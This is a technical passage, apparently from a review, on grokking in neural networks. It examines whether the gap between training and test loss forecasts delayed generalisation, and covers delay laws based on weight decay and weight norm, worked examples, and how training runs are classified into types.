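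A harder problem is that networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour the generalising circuit in a similar way. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. On their account, the network first fits the training set using the internal features it started with, which researchers call lazy training, and only later learns features that suit the task. They were able to eliminate grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by changing the scale of its output, which controls how lazy the training is. Yet in their tests that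 transformer soon stopped behaving lazily and grokked anyway, so they describe the shift from lazy training to feature learning as sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

Both accounts explain a gap that rises and later falls, so an observer cannot identify the mechanism from the shape alone. They differ on the weight norm. A large norm often goes with poor generalisation, and in *Omnigrok* (2022) the test loss forms a U when plotted against the norm, so a network that starts with very large weights can improve as they shrink. But grokking can also happen without a falling norm.

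### How high the gap rises

Confident mistakes push the test loss above the chance loss. A memorising circuit can produce large logits, and nothing in training stops it from assigning them to wrong answers on inputs outside the training set.

Varma and colleagues' simulation makes this precise. There are K possible answers. On a training example, the memorising circuit adds a logit m to the correct answer, and on a test example it adds m to one wrong answer. The generalising circuit adds a logit g to the correct answer in both cases. All other logits are 0. Leaving out the penalty for weight decay, which is the same for both losses,

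training loss = −ln[e^(g+m) / (e^(g+m) + K − 1)]

test loss = −ln[e^g / (e^g + e^m + K − 2)]

Before the generalising circuit appears, g is 0, and subtracting the first line from the second leaves exactly m. So in this model, the gap at its peak is the size of the memorising logit.

The network needs a larger m to fit a training set with more classes. To give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, it needs a logit of ln(K − 1) + ln 99, which is 4.6 for two classes, 9.2 for 97 and 11.5 for 1,000. A task with more classes therefore has a higher peak even if the network fits it equally well.

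Weight decay limits the peak by limiting the logits. In the calculation above, reducing the penalty on the memorising logit tenfold would raise the logit by 2.3 and widen the gap. Without weight decay, cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits up for as long as training continues. This probably explains why the test loss in Power and colleagues' division run rose for almost 100,000 steps, whereas in the runs with weight decay it rose early and then levelled off. The gap in the division run therefore peaked close to the start of generalisation, but a gap with a long plateau can peak almost anywhere along it.

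Real networks may be less confident on unseen inputs than on memorised ones. If a network chooses among 97 answers, and on each test example gives one wrong answer a logit of u and the other 96, including the correct one, a logit of 0, its test loss is ln(96 + e^u).

| Logit of the wrong answer, u | Test loss with 97 classes (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.57 |
| 2.6 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 5.01 |
| 8 | 8.03 |
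| 14 | 14.00 |

The loss depends almost entirely on the number of classes when the logits are small, and on the logit when they are large. The peaks of about 4.7 nats in *Unveiling Generalization Gaps* correspond to a wrong logit of only 2.6, while the final test loss of the network with tuned initialisation corresponds to a wrong logit of about 14.

The choice of loss function changes the scale of the gap. With squared error, the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. A network that outputs only zeros has a total squared error of 1 per example, and one that outputs 1 for a single wrong answer and 0 for the rest has an error of 2. A confident mistake therefore only doubles the error, and training gives the network no reason to push its outputs beyond 1. The test loss can still rise under squared error, as it did when Kumar and colleagues trained a network on a quadratic function.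 They split the test error into parts and found that the early rise came from a linear component, which helped the network fit its training points but was not part of the true function. Because the scales differ, a peak height measured in squared error can't be meaningfully compared with one measured in nats.

Accuracy behaves differently from loss in the same run because it cannot fall below zero, however wrong the network becomes. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, 2023) found that, on modular division, the temporary worsening on test examples was more pronounced in the loss than in the accuracy, where it was visible only on a logarithmic scale.

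### Why the gap can fall before accuracy moves

The same model shows why an observer might hope for a warning. In a hypothetical test example with 97 possible answers, the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 8. The generalising circuit slowly raises the right answer's logit, g, while the other 95 stay at 0.

| g | Probability of right answer | Test loss | Gap | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
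| 0 | 0.03% | 8.03 | 8.00 | wrong |
| 4 | 1.7% | 4.05 | 4.05 | wrong |
| 7.9 | 47% | 0.76 | 0.76 | wrong |
| 8.1 | 52% | 0.66 | 0.66 | right |

The accuracy on this example is zero until g passes 8, and then it is one. By then, the gap has shrunk by more than 90%. If every test example behaved this way, accuracy would not change until the very end, while the gap would have been falling since g began to grow.

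In an actual handover, the memorising logit shrinks as g grows. Suppose it loses one unit for every unit g gains, so the two always add up to 8. The training loss then stays at 0.03 nats, and the answer flips earlier, at g = 4, when the test loss is 1.32 nats. The gap still falls by 6.7 of its 8 nats before the flip.

The example gives the order of events in units of g, not in training steps. If g climbs from 0 to 8 within 200 steps, the warning comes at most 200 steps ahead. A real test set also contains easy and hard examples, which the network starts to get right at different times, so accuracy starts to rise before the average example is right. The order can even reverse. If 90% of test examples have a loss of zero and the rest have a loss of 20 nats, accuracy is 90% but the average test loss is still 2 nats.

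### Grokking in loss and grokking in accuracy

The amount of warning the gap gives depends on whether the delay appears in the loss or the accuracy. In what Kumar and colleagues call grokking in loss, the training loss falls first while the test loss stays level or rises, and the test loss falls later. Grokking in accuracy is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has risen. They argue that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy, but not the reverse. This holds for the tasks they tried but isn't logically necessary, because test loss can fall a long way without any answer becoming right.

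The longest lead occurs when only accuracy groks. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model to copy another linear model and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold, ε. Training and test loss both fall smoothly from the start, but test loss falls more slowly. With 0.9 input dimensions per training example, test loss ends up about 380 times as large as training loss. Test accuracy follows directly from test loss. It is 8% when the loss is 100 times ε, 25% at 10 times ε, 68% at ε and 95% at a quarter of ε. On a plot this looks like a sudden late success, but Levi and colleagues stress that nothing happens in the model when its loss crosses the threshold. An observer could forecast the jump well in advance by extending the loss curve, but could also move the jump by choosing another ε.

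Kumar and colleagues trained one network to imitate another, and again defined accuracy by a threshold. In the same run, some thresholds gave a dramatic grokking curve and others gave none. The training and test losses stayed close together throughout, so the gap did not rise and fall. The gap account would not apply to such a run, and arguably there would be nothing for it to explain.

On modular arithmetic, the gap gives much less warning. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss and test accuracy began to improve at about the same time. Nanda and colleagues report that test loss began to drop at epoch 9,400 and that the network generalised at around epoch 10,000. On these rounded figures, the gap gave about 600 epochs of warning, after 8,000 epochs without any. In one of Kumar and colleagues' runs, a two-layer network reached perfect training accuracy when its training loss was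 about 0.06. Its test loss fell below that level between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, just as the network generalised, as measured by accuracy, so only the start of the fall could have given any warning.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) provide an especially clean test in *Emergence in non-neural models*, because their training loss is always zero, which makes the gap equal to the test loss. They used a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples. Their algorithm fits the training set perfectly, finds which input directions affect the predictions most, rescales the inputs accordingly, and repeats. In a run on addition modulo 59, test loss and accuracy barely moved in the first eight or so iterations. The loss began to fall around iteration 10, and accuracy jumped to 100% a few iterations later.

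Throughout the flat stretch, the features improved steadily towards a striped pattern that makes modular arithmetic easy. Mallinar and colleagues also found that the loss on the correct output closely followed the total loss, so averaging over all the outputs was not hiding progress on the correct one. They conclude that the transition "is not predicted by training or test loss". This is true during the flat stretch, when a forecast would have been most useful, but after it the transition could be predicted from their curves a few iterations ahead.

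### Is a falling gap a forecast?

Whether a falling gap can forecast grokking depends on which event counts as grokking. If the event is test accuracy passing 95%, a gap that starts to fall beforehand has a positive lead time and can serve as a forecast. But its lead time is zero or negative if the event is the start of generalisation. In the worked example, the gap falls because the right answer is already gaining probability, which is partial generalisation that accuracy is too coarse to show. The delay is longer in Nanda and colleagues' run, where the circuit had been forming for thousands of epochs before the gap moved.

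The gap can fall even if the network learns nothing about the right answers, because the test loss also drops when the network becomes less confident in its wrong answers. In the example with 97 classes, shrinking the wrong logit on unseen inputs from 8 to 0 would lower the test loss from 8.03 to 4.57. If the network kept its confidence on the training set, the gap would fall by about the same amount.

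The chance loss, ln K, offers a partial check. When the answers are evenly balanced, a network cannot get its average test loss below ln K without some information about which answers are right. In the example with a fixed wrong logit of 8, the test loss falls below ln K when g is about 3.5, well before the answer flips at 8. A test loss below ln K is therefore evidence of partial generalisation, but one that has fallen from its peak and is still above ln K is ambiguous. The check requires the test loss itself, because the gap can also fall below ln K when the training loss rises. A network that passes the check may still fail to learn the whole rule. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs stalled at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs.

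## What sets the length of the delay, and does the curve reveal it?

In theories of grokking, the length of the delay depends on quantities such as the strength of weight decay, the size of the weights and the size of the network. An experimenter can set or measure most of these, but few of them have a clear effect on the early loss curves. Two runs can therefore start with almost the same gap and take very different times to generalise.

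### A fast fit and a slow drift

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. They proved that when the weight decay λ is very weak, training has two phases. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions with equally low training loss. Then, at a time of about 1/λ, they start to drift along this set towards solutions with a smaller weight norm.

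Time in gradient flow corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so the drift sets in after about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, that is 1,000 steps for λ = 1 and 10,000 steps for λ = 0.1.

In one experiment, a model was trained on half the entries of a 20-by-20 table of numbers that had a simple hidden structure, and it had to fill in the rest. The weight decay, λ, was 0.001. The training loss soon dropped to zero, while the test loss stayed high. The weight norm began to fall at around time 1,000, which is 1/λ, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the whole table.

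The proof shows that early training becomes identical to training without weight decay as λ approaches zero. Two runs with λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001 would therefore have nearly the same loss curves at first, although the drift would take about ten times as long with the smaller λ. The experimenter knows λ from the settings, but could not work it out from the early curves.

Boursier and colleagues stress that their result is only about optimisation. It shows that the weight norm falls, but not that the test loss does. The proof also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the training examples perfectly, such as modular arithmetic with cross-entropy, because without weight decay the weights would then grow forever.

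### A delay law based on the weight norm

A simple calculation turns this picture into a number of steps. Weight decay alone shrinks the squared weight norm V by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. Shrinking by a constant fraction takes a time that depends on the logarithm of the ratio between start and end:

steps = (1/2ηλ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) proposes that the grokking delay is, up to a constant factor, (1/ηλ) log(V_mem/V_post), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. V_mem is the squared norm of the network's weights when it has memorised its training set, and V_post is the squared norm after it has grokked.

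The paper tests the law in 293 runs, mostly on modular addition. In ten runs modulo 97 with ηλ = 0.001, V typically fell from about 3,900 to about 300. Weight decay alone would take about 1,280 steps to produce this drop, and the average delay was 1,000 steps. The paper's printed predictions match the pure decay rate of 0.002 per step, although they are described as using a fitted rate of 0.0014, which would give about 1,800 steps.

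The law gets the direction right when the modulus changes, but it underestimates the size of the effect.

| Modulus | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

This pattern casts doubt on peak height as a predictor of the delay. The chance loss rises from 3.97 nats for modulus 53 to 4.84 for modulus 127. If the gap peaked near the chance loss in these runs, the runs with the highest peaks had the shortest delays.

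The dependence on the learning rate is also only approximate. Cutting η to a twentieth should make grokking take about 20 times as long, but the average time rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000. Weight decay worked as expected only in a middle range. All runs grokked for λ between 0.1 and 1, none did within 15,000 steps at 0.01 or below, and only 3 of 10 did at λ = 2.

Truong and colleagues also used the law to forecast the delay. Once training accuracy reaches 99%, their method records V_mem, tracks the norm for another 50 to 100 steps, and extrapolates its decline. They tested it on 60 runs with the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay. In 50 of them, the input also included an equals sign, which raised V_mem from about 3,700 to about 5,600. The average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too long. This is weak evidence, because the standard deviation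 of the delays was only about 19% of their mean. Guessing the average delay every time would have given an average error of about 15%, assuming roughly normal variation, though it would have taken earlier runs to know that average.

The team's follow-up, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is a much better test. The team used runs with one combination of settings to estimate two constants, a correction to the decay rate and the norm at which test accuracy jumps. They then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings, with an average error of 17.7%. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, so guessing the same delay for every run would have done badly.

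They also tested whether the shrinking norm is a cause of grokking. In six runs, they either froze the norm or switched off weight decay as soon as the network had memorised its training set. None of the six grokked, while all three unchanged runs did. A smaller norm was not enough, because the weights also had to change direction by about 47 degrees. In the six altered runs, the weights turned by only about 12 degrees.

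These forecasts require access to the weights. The training curve contributes only the time at which memorisation ends.

### The same delay from different mechanisms

Other theories derive the same time scale in different ways. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large starting weights and small weight decay can produce a sharp late rise in test accuracy. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) derives bounds on the grokking time for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves linear models trained with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. The delay is again proportional to 1/(ηλ), but multiplied by one minus the momentum coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.9 makes it a tenth as long as without momentum.

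Linear models like these have fixed features, so their late improvement can't come from learning new ones. But in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling for networks that do learn features. In their theory, weight decay stops the network from fitting its training examples exactly. The remaining error is proportionally largest for the patterns that the current features represent worst, and it slowly strengthens the features needed for the task. They found the predicted scaling on modular addition across an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays.

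Pracher and colleagues conclude that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can't by itself distinguish feature learning from training with fixed features. Someone who measured the plateau's length exactly still would not know which process had ended it.

### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

Some networks have no delay at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain this as a race between two processes whose speeds depend on model size. They trained small transformers of many widths on modular division and measured two times for each:

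- **Generalisation time:** the number of epochs until test accuracy reaches 99%.
- **Memorisation time:** the number of epochs the same network needs to fit random labels that contain as much information as the training set.

A network groks if it memorises the training answers faster than it learns the rule. If it learns the rule first, there is no delay. Larger networks do both faster, but size speeds up memorisation more, because the same data takes up a smaller share of a larger network's capacity.

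For division modulo 97, Song and Ye's fitted formulas predict that a network with 100,000 parameters needs about 1,300 epochs to memorise and 290 to generalise, so it should generalise immediately. With 300,000 parameters, they predict about 22 epochs to memorise and 84 to generalise, so the network should grok.

Across ten prime moduli, the network size at which the two times cross had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began. Consistent grokking, defined as a delay in all ten seeds, began at a size about 32% below the crossing. This offset changed with the training settings, so exact predictions need a new calibration each time. The formulas also implied that no network, whatever its size, would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Some networks did grok consistently at 173, 181 and 191, all within the estimate's margin of error, but none did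 at 193, 197 or 199.

Early loss curves contain some of this information. If the test loss falls with the training loss, the network is generalising without a delay. If a gap opens, the training curve shows how quickly the network is memorising, but the generalisation time remains unknown until the network generalises. Song and Ye obtained their two times from separate training runs, one of them on random labels.

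### Core and nuisance features

Gning and Dohmatob study a model simple enough to solve with formulas, so they can calculate how much an early curve reveals about the delay. The task is to tell apart two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input contains one core feature, equal to the label multiplied by a small number ε, and d nuisance features, which are random noise. The core feature always identifies the class, but its signal is faint. The nuisance features are useless on new examples, but in a training set of n examples they match the labels partly by chance, so the model can use them to memorise those examples.

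For an input with label y and nuisance features z, the output is

f(x) = θy + z·w

The vector w contains the weights on the nuisance features. The core coefficient θ equals εuv, where u and v are two trainable weights. A perfect model has θ = 1 and w = 0. Training minimises the squared error plus weight decay.

In the fast phase, the nuisance weights settle while θ hardly moves. If there are nine nuisance features for every ten training examples and θ starts at 0.01, the model ends this phase classifying about 99.9% of the training examples correctly but only about 50% of new ones.

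The slow phase depends on the errors that the nuisance features cannot remove. These errors push θ upwards, but the push is weak because ε is small. Growth is also proportional to θ itself, because u and v each grow in proportion to the other. As θ rises, the errors shrink and growth slows down again. The result is a logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit:

dθ/ds = θ(1 − β − θ)

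We measure time s in units of 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)), so a weaker signal or more nuisance features per example makes everything take longer. The effective weight decay, β, is λ/(ε(1 − d/n)). If β is below 1, θ approaches 1 − β.

Solving the equation gives the hitting time H, the time θ needs to rise from its starting value θ₀ to a chosen level δ:

H = [1/(1 − β)] × ln[ (1 − θ₀ − β)δ / (θ₀(1 − β − δ)) ]

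The formula applies only if δ is below 1 − β, because otherwise θ never reaches δ. Gning and Dohmatob checked their predictions in simulations, including some with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features. When the model reached the target accuracy, it did so close to the predicted time.

### A worked example

Suppose θ starts at 0.01 and the level of interest is 0.9. Without weight decay,

H = ln[(0.99 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.1)] = ln 891 = 6.79

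With β = 0.05, H rises to 7.82. With β = 0.11, θ can't rise above 0.89, so it never reaches 0.9.

With loss measured as half the squared error and nine nuisance features for every ten examples, the training loss in the slow phase is 0.05(1 − θ)² and the test loss is 5(1 − θ)². The gap is therefore 4.95(1 − θ)².

| β | θ at time 1 | Gap at time 1 | θ at time 5 | Final θ | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
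| 0 | 0.027 | 4.69 | 0.60 | 1 | 6.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 4.70 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 7.82 |
| 0.11 | 0.024 | 4.72 | 0.44 | 0.89 | never |

At time 1, the gaps with β = 0 and β = 0.11 differ by only 0.6%, and the test accuracies are 50.4% and 50.3%. Ordinary measurement noise could easily hide differences this small. By time 5 the curves clearly differ, but the run without weight decay is then almost three quarters of the way to the event.

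More precise measurements would not fully solve the problem, because different causes can produce the same early growth. For example, a run with no weight decay, the same starting θ and an 11% weaker signal matches the run with β = 0.11 early on. Measured on the same time scale, both have θ = 0.0240 at time 1. The run with the weaker signal passes 0.9 at time 7.63 and approaches 1, whereas the run with β = 0.11 levels off at 0.89. The early curve shows how fast θ is growing, but the limit becomes visible only once θ is large enough for its growth to slow.

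The example supports Gning and Dohmatob's warning about inferring causes from curves. In their model, a long plateau can result from a weak signal, a small starting θ, nearly as many nuisance features as examples, or weight decay close to the critical value. Anyone who knows these quantities can calculate when the plateau will end, but the beginning of the curve alone doesn't reliably show which of them are causing it.

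### What the example leaves out

The example tracks the core coefficient θ, but test accuracy depends on θ divided by the norm of the nuisance weights. With nine nuisance features for every ten examples, a final θ of 0.89 still gives a test accuracy of 99.65%, so the run that never reaches 0.9 has generalised by any ordinary standard. Accuracy in this setting would stay below 95% only if β exceeded 0.17.

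With 395 nuisance features for 400 examples, the same θ of 0.89 would give only about 82% accuracy, because the nuisance weights are larger. Gning and Dohmatob show that when the number of nuisance features is this close to the number of examples, a model can learn the core feature almost completely and still need much more training to reach its target accuracy, or never reach it.

The model is also much simpler than a transformer learning modular addition. Its core feature is present in the input from the start and training only amplifies it, whereas the transformer has to construct its features. Gning and Dohmatob say the next step is to study models that must discover their features. The early curves of such networks might contain clues that this model's curves lack, so experiments are needed to find out how much those curves reveal.

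Knowing the weight decay λ isn't enough to predict the delay either, because its effect depends on which mechanism causes the delay. In the norm-based delay law, stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay because the weights shrink faster. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, it lengthens the delay because it holds back the core coefficient.

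## Can the shape of the curves identify the phase or type of a training run?

Classifying a finished run is easier than forecasting one in progress, because the whole curve is available. Researchers sort runs into types by whether and when training and test accuracy rise. These labels describe the curves well, but they depend on thresholds and on the length of the run. Curves with the same label can also have different causes.

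### Four outcomes from two accuracy curves

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) divides runs into four types based on whether training accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps, whether test accuracy did too, and whether the two events were less than 1,000 steps apart. The last column of the table adds what the gap in loss would typically do.

| Type | Training accuracy above 90% | Test accuracy above 90% | Delay | Gap in loss |
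|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps | stays small |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more | opens, later closes |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – | opens and stays open |
| Confusion | no | no | – | usually stays small |

The gap follows only three patterns across the four types, because it stays small in both comprehension, the best outcome, and confusion, the worst. The level of either loss is enough to tell these two apart.

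The thresholds are conventions, and moving them changes the labels. In Power and colleagues' division run, the best-known example of grokking, test accuracy had barely improved by step 100,000, so it counts as memorisation under these rules. In Truong and colleagues' runs on modular addition, the average delay was 585 steps for modulo 127, so a typical run would count as comprehension, but 2,086 steps for modulo 53, which would count as grokking. The learning rate can also change the label. If a lower rate makes a network follow the same path at half the speed, a delay of 700 steps becomes 1,400, and the run changes from comprehension to grokking even though the network learned the same things in the same order.

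Whether a run counts as "memorisation" also depends on how long it is trained, so researchers need a rule for when to call it a failure. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) takes the time a network needs to generalise from a given share of the data, adds 1,000 steps, and counts runs with other settings as failures if they haven't generalised by then. It also counts every run that generalises as grokking, so its positive examples can include runs that Liu and colleagues would call comprehension.

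*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) used a measure that needs no accuracy thresholds. It smoothed the training and test curves, then calculated the correlation between their changes from each checkpoint to the next. For a transformer on modular addition, the correlation turned negative at the settings that produced grokking. But the measure uses the whole run, and the correlation could also be negative for a network that memorises and never generalises, since its test loss can rise while its training loss falls.

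### Settings and data that change the type

To see what separates the four types, Liu and colleagues studied a small model of addition. The model gives each number a trainable position on a line, adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a second network, the decoder, which produces the answer. They varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and recorded the type of each run. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the model memorised the training set if weight decay was weak and failed to fit it if weight decay was strong. Grokking occurred in a band of settings between memorisation and comprehension.

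Liu and colleagues found a similar map for a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. With enough dropout in the decoder, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. They suggest that grokking is an undesirable state caused by badly tuned settings.

The types differ in how the small model arranges the numbers. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8, and the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those of 6 and 8. The decoder then also answers 14 for the unseen sum 5 + 9. Liu and colleagues could predict the model's accuracy on the full table from how many of these equalities held. For the numbers 0 to 9, their theory predicts that a training set with more than about 40% of the possible sums usually forces such an arrangement, and their experiments showed a transition at about the same point.

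The choice of training examples can matter as much as their number. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half the table for addition modulo 97. It grokked when the half was chosen at random. They then changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always both in the training set or both in the test set. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, test accuracy stayed low and the test loss did not fall.

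The reason may be that the symmetric split covers only half of the table's 4,753 different sums, ignoring order. A random half of the table covers about three quarters of them, because it often includes a + b but not b + a. When Tian and colleagues lowered the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%, grokking gradually returned.

The failed runs also had sudden spikes in the training loss, which earlier researchers had associated with grokking. So these spikes don't identify a run that will grok, even among runs with the same model, task and number of examples.

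### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows, but applying the rule does not. Varma and colleagues therefore expect a critical dataset size at which the memorising circuit and the rule circuit are equally efficient. Well above that size, weight decay favours the rule and the network groks. Well below it, memorising needs smaller weights than the rule, so weight decay does not push the network to switch.

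This led them to predict two further types of run, which they then found in experiments. In ungrokking, a network that has already grokked continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, and its test accuracy falls back to a low level, so the gap between the training and test curves opens again. Removing some of the old examples is enough to cause this, without the training on new examples that often makes neural networks forget. Varma and colleagues also predicted that final test accuracy would change sharply as the reduced set crossed the critical size, and would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

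Semi-grokking occurs when the training set is close to the critical size. Test accuracy rises late, as in grokking, but settles at a partial level, such as 83% in one run. In theory, a network trained on a set this size may end up with only one of the circuits, possibly depending on its random starting weights, or with a mixture of both. Only the mixture gives partial accuracy in a single run. Averaging over several seeds can hide the difference, because a mean accuracy of 50% could come from ten networks that each score 50%, or from five that score 100% and five that score 0%.

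A loss curve can't distinguish semi-grokking from slow grokking while training continues. If 17% of the test examples still have a loss of 8 nats and the rest have almost none, the test loss is about 1.36 nats. A run on its way to full generalisation also passes through that level.

Another, simpler possible explanation for a partial score is that the network has learned only that a + b equals b + a. It could then answer every test question that has the same two numbers as a training example in reverse order. If the training set is a random 3,000 of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, this alone would give a test accuracy of about 23%.

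### Similar test curves, opposite weight norms

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers with weight decay on addition modulo 113, and changed the networks' size by varying the hidden size, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol internally.

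They measured two limits for these networks, the critical dataset size and the memorisation capacity. To find the critical dataset size, they trained networks with hidden sizes from 32 to 64 on 2,000 to 4,000 examples, using 11 random seeds for each combination. Networks with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000 examples for nearly perfect test accuracy, and those with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. To measure memorisation capacity, they gave all 12,769 pairs random answers, with the same answer for a + b and b + a, and found that larger networks could memorise more of them.

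Where the training set falls relative to these two limits determines which of four dynamics a run follows. Huang and colleagues illustrate each dynamic with one run.

| Dynamic | Hidden size | Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 8 | 3,000 | partial, then rises further | zero, then rises |
| Ungrokking | 32 | 2,600 | perfect early | stays negligible |
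| Semi-grokking | 32 | 3,000 | perfect early | rises late to a middling level |
| Grokking | 64 | 3,000 | perfect early | rises late to nearly 100% |

Here "ungrokking" means that the network never generalises, which Liu and colleagues would call memorisation. Varma and colleagues use the word when a network generalises and then loses that ability.

Progression occurs when the training set is too large for the network to memorise. The network first memorises part of it while test accuracy stays at zero, and later improves on both the training and test sets. The pattern was not reliable across five runs with different seeds. The networks learned the rule at different speeds, and not all of them showed a clear transition.

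The test curves in progression and grokking look similar, with a long flat stretch followed by a rise, but the weight norm increases during the rise in progression and decreases in grokking. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what drives learning in each case. In progression, the network has a substantial training loss that it cannot remove by memorising, so learning the rule reduces the loss directly, and the weights grow. In grokking, weight decay drives the change, so the weights shrink.

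The training curve also separates the two, since training accuracy is still well below 100% when a network in progression begins to generalise. The gap alone may not show this difference. If the training loss falls from 2 to 0.5 nats while the test loss falls from 7 to 1, the gap shrinks from 5 to 0.5, just as it does when the training loss stays at zero and the test loss falls from 5 to 0.5.

A rising weight norm is evidence of progression only in a setting like this one, where training includes weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without weight decay while its norm increased, so anyone relying on the norm alone would misclassify it.

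The four dynamics also explain a form of double descent over model size. With 2,600 training examples, test accuracy improved as the hidden size grew, then dropped to zero for hidden sizes between 24 and 40, and recovered in larger networks. The smallest networks were in progression, the middle ones only memorised, and the largest began to semi-grok. The dip did not appear with 4,000 or 5,000 examples. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would widen the dip, and confirmed it with (a + b)² modulo 113. With 3,000 examples, networks with a hidden size of 24 failed completely on the harder rule but not on plain addition. Huang and colleagues also used the framework to study emergence over scale, by mixing addition with a pure memorisation task.

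### Delayed generalisation on handwritten digits

According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, grokking outside algorithmic tasks usually requires greatly enlarging the starting weights. The studies they know of that don't do this report ordinary generalisation.

The standard example comes from *Omnigrok* and uses MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues reproduced it and argue that it is not genuine grokking. The network's final test accuracy was only about 80%, and they note that a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST. However, the network was trained on only 1,000 images, so if the support vector machine was trained on all 60,000, part of its lead would come from the extra data.

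Their main evidence comes from inside the network, which they divide into two parts. The encoder, which is everything before the last layer, turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation. The readout is the last layer, which turns the representation into scores for the possible answers. They examined the two parts at many points in training with three measurements:

- **Linear probe:** they freeze the encoder, train a new readout on the same training set with strong weight decay, and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the new readout does much better on test images, the encoder contains useful information that the existing readout fails to use.
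- **Critical dimension:** they project the representations onto randomly chosen directions and find how many directions are needed to keep the classes separable by a flat boundary at least half the time. A lower number means that the classes are better separated.
- **Label alignment:** they measure how closely the similarities between representations match the labels. Under simplifying assumptions, this is proportional to how fast a new readout would begin to learn.

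Chou and colleagues combined these into four warning signs.

| Warning sign | Evidence | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted readout | The network's gap between training and test accuracy is much larger than the probe's | MNIST |
| Worsening representation | Probe accuracy falls or stalls while the critical dimension rises | MNIST and double descent |
| Underused representation | The probe is much more accurate than the network | Double descent |
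| False alignment | Representations match incorrect labels better than correct ones | Double descent |

On MNIST, the encoder got worse before test accuracy improved. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity (where the answer depends on three of 40 inputs), the encoder began to improve before test accuracy did. Depending on the task and network, about 20% to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training examples, and about 5% to 50% on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. The accuracy curves had the same delay on MNIST as on the other tasks, even though the encoder first changed in the opposite direction.

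As a control, Chou and colleagues trained the MNIST network with ordinary starting weights instead of weights six times as large, and on 10,000 images instead of 1,000. The delay and the warning signs both disappeared. Because they changed both settings at once, the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

Grokking on the algorithmic tasks also vanished when Chou and colleagues changed the settings, so the disappearance of the delay does not by itself show that the original effect was an artefact. For one network on permutations, they reduced the scale of the output layer to a hundredth and raised the share of data used for training from 42% to 75%. The case for treating MNIST differently therefore depends on the worsening representation. Even on MNIST, the network learned something that carried over to new images, since its accuracy was above the 10% expected from guessing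 among ten digits.

### Epoch-wise double descent

In epoch-wise double descent, the training loss keeps decreasing during a single run while the test error rises and then falls again, so the gap grows and then shrinks, as it does in grokking. Chou and colleagues studied it by training ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They mislabeled 0%, 10% or 20% of the photographs and kept the labels fixed throughout training.

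With wrong labels in the training set, test accuracy reached an early peak, dropped, and later partly recovered. During the drop, the probe's accuracy stalled and the critical dimension rose. During the recovery, the representations matched the wrong training labels more closely than the correct ones. Without wrong labels, test accuracy did not drop and the warning signs did not appear. This control is cleaner than the one for MNIST because only the labels changed.

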